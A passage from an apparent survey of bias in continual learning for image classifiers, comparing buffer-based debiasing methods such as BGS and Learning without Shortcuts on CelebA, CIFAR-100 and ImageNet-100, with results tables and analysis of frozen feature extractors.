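| Dataset | Method | Buffer size with BGS | Accuracy without BGS | Accuracy with BGS | Bias without BGS | Bias with BGS |
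|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LWF | 2,000 | 67.8% | 70.8% | 28.3% | 18.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Replay | 2,000 | 67.9% | 66.3% | 25.6% | 18.1% |
| CelebA | EWC | 320 | 95.0% | 89.7% | 28.4% | 16.7% |
| CelebA | Replay | 320 | 94.9% | 94.7% | 27.3% | 24.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | iCaRL | 2,000 | 36.8% | 41.8% | 34.6% | 12.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | EEIL | 2,000 | 46.5% | 43.0% | 26.5% | 17.5% |

BGS reduced bias in every case. Its effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of five points to a loss of more than five. The replay results are the fairest test because replay stored the same number of pictures with and without BGS. LWF and EWC normally store none, so they may have benefited from the buffer itself. With iCaRL, which classifies by class means, BGS retrained the whole network, so that result does not show the effect of a new head alone.

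BGS needs a group label for every candidate training image. That becomes difficult when a task has several spurious attributes or one with many possible values. Lee and colleagues also note that the extractor may remain biased after the head has changed.

### A buffer without group labels

*Towards Unbiased Continual Learning* (Capitani, Bonicelli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Learning without Shortcuts, a method that does not use group labels in training. At the start of each task, it divides the pictures of each class into eight clusters based on features from a frozen pretrained model. The network then learns to predict each picture's cluster as well as its label, and the method gives more weight to small clusters and clusters with many errors.

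The method fills its replay buffer according to each picture's loss after five passes through the task's data. By then the network has usually learned the easy misleading cue, so pictures that contradict the cue tend to have a high loss. The method divides the range of losses into equal intervals and reserves the same number of places for each, so high-loss pictures get far more places than in a random sample. It also trains the network to keep its earlier cluster predictions for the stored pictures.

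Capitani and colleagues tested this on two sequences of eight CelebA tasks, such as recognising eyeglasses or blond hair, in which the attribute matched gender 95% of the time. A third sequence had four tumour-detection tasks, with the hospital as the spurious attribute. All methods started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and continued to train it. DER++ is a replay method that stores the model's earlier outputs along with past pictures. Each buffer held 1,024 pictures.

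| Method | Group labels | Worst group, CelebA 1 | Worst group, CelebA 2 | Worst group, tumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | No | 14.9% | 8.1% | 48.5% |
| DER++ | No | 21.8% | 18.0% | 53.4% |
| BGS | Yes | 55.7% | 56.6% | 77.6% |
| Learning without Shortcuts | No | 58.8% | 50.9% | 80.4% |

Learning without Shortcuts roughly matched BGS in worst-group accuracy, although BGS's average accuracy was three to six points higher on the CelebA sequences. Most of the gain came from the buffer. When Capitani and colleagues filled the buffer at random but kept the rest of their method, worst-group accuracy on the first CelebA sequence was 17.9%, compared with 57.0% for the loss-based buffer. Giving all clusters equal weight lowered worst-group accuracy by only two to six points on the three sequences.

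By the end of eight tasks, a random buffer would hold 128 pictures per task, only about six of which would contradict the gender cue. Choosing pictures by loss has a weakness too, since blur or a wrong label can raise a picture's loss. Class imbalance can also raise the loss of whole groups, but every CelebA task in this test had equal numbers of pictures in both classes.

### Freezing a pretrained extractor

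Lee and colleagues trained their networks from random weights, and Capitani and colleagues kept training a pretrained one. Neither group measured bias transfer with an extractor frozen from the start, so we have to infer what would happen.

Freezing the extractor would stop biased tasks from changing the features, which is the effect Lee and colleagues found when they compared features for colour and grey pictures. Biases from pretraining would remain, like the sensitivity to yellow squares that Salman and colleagues created. If a biased first task changes the extractor before it is frozen, later tasks inherit those features unchanged. This is a risk for the methods from McDonnell and colleagues and from Momeni and colleagues that adapt the extractor on the first task.

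The heads could still learn bias. The closest evidence is Javed and colleagues' first experiment, in which an ordinary head relied on colour even though the features were fixed and encoded the digit without error. If each task has its own head and the old heads are frozen, training on one task cannot change the weights of another. But if the prediction is the class with the highest score across all heads, a biased head can still cause pictures from other tasks to be misclassified. Suppose a picture of a piano scores 3 as a piano and 0 as a carton, and a watermark adds 4 to the carton score. The watermarked piano is then classified as a carton, although no weight for "piano" has changed.

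With a single shared head, a biased task can affect predictions on both earlier and later tasks through the head's weights. Least squares on pooled statistics prevents later tasks from overwriting earlier ones, but each biased task still adds its spurious correlation to those statistics. For example, suppose the core feature equals the label plus noise with variance 0.25, and the spurious feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label 90% of the time in biased tasks and 50% in balanced ones. Over five tasks of equal size, the head's weight on the spurious feature is 4% of its weight on the core feature if one task is biased, 9% if two are, and 27% if four are.

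A shared linear head would have an advantage when tasks have opposite biases. It has one weight for gender, so it cannot use gender one way for closed mouths and the opposite way for open mouths unless some feature represents the combination of gender and mouth state. A general extractor may supply such features, and the random nonlinear features in McDonnell and colleagues' method make them more likely.

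Freezing the extractor does not correct an imbalance in the replay buffer. If only six of 128 stored pictures contradict the cue, only six of the stored feature vectors come from such pictures. But a frozen extractor suits BGS well, because the stored features never become outdated and the biased tasks can change only the head, which BGS retrains.
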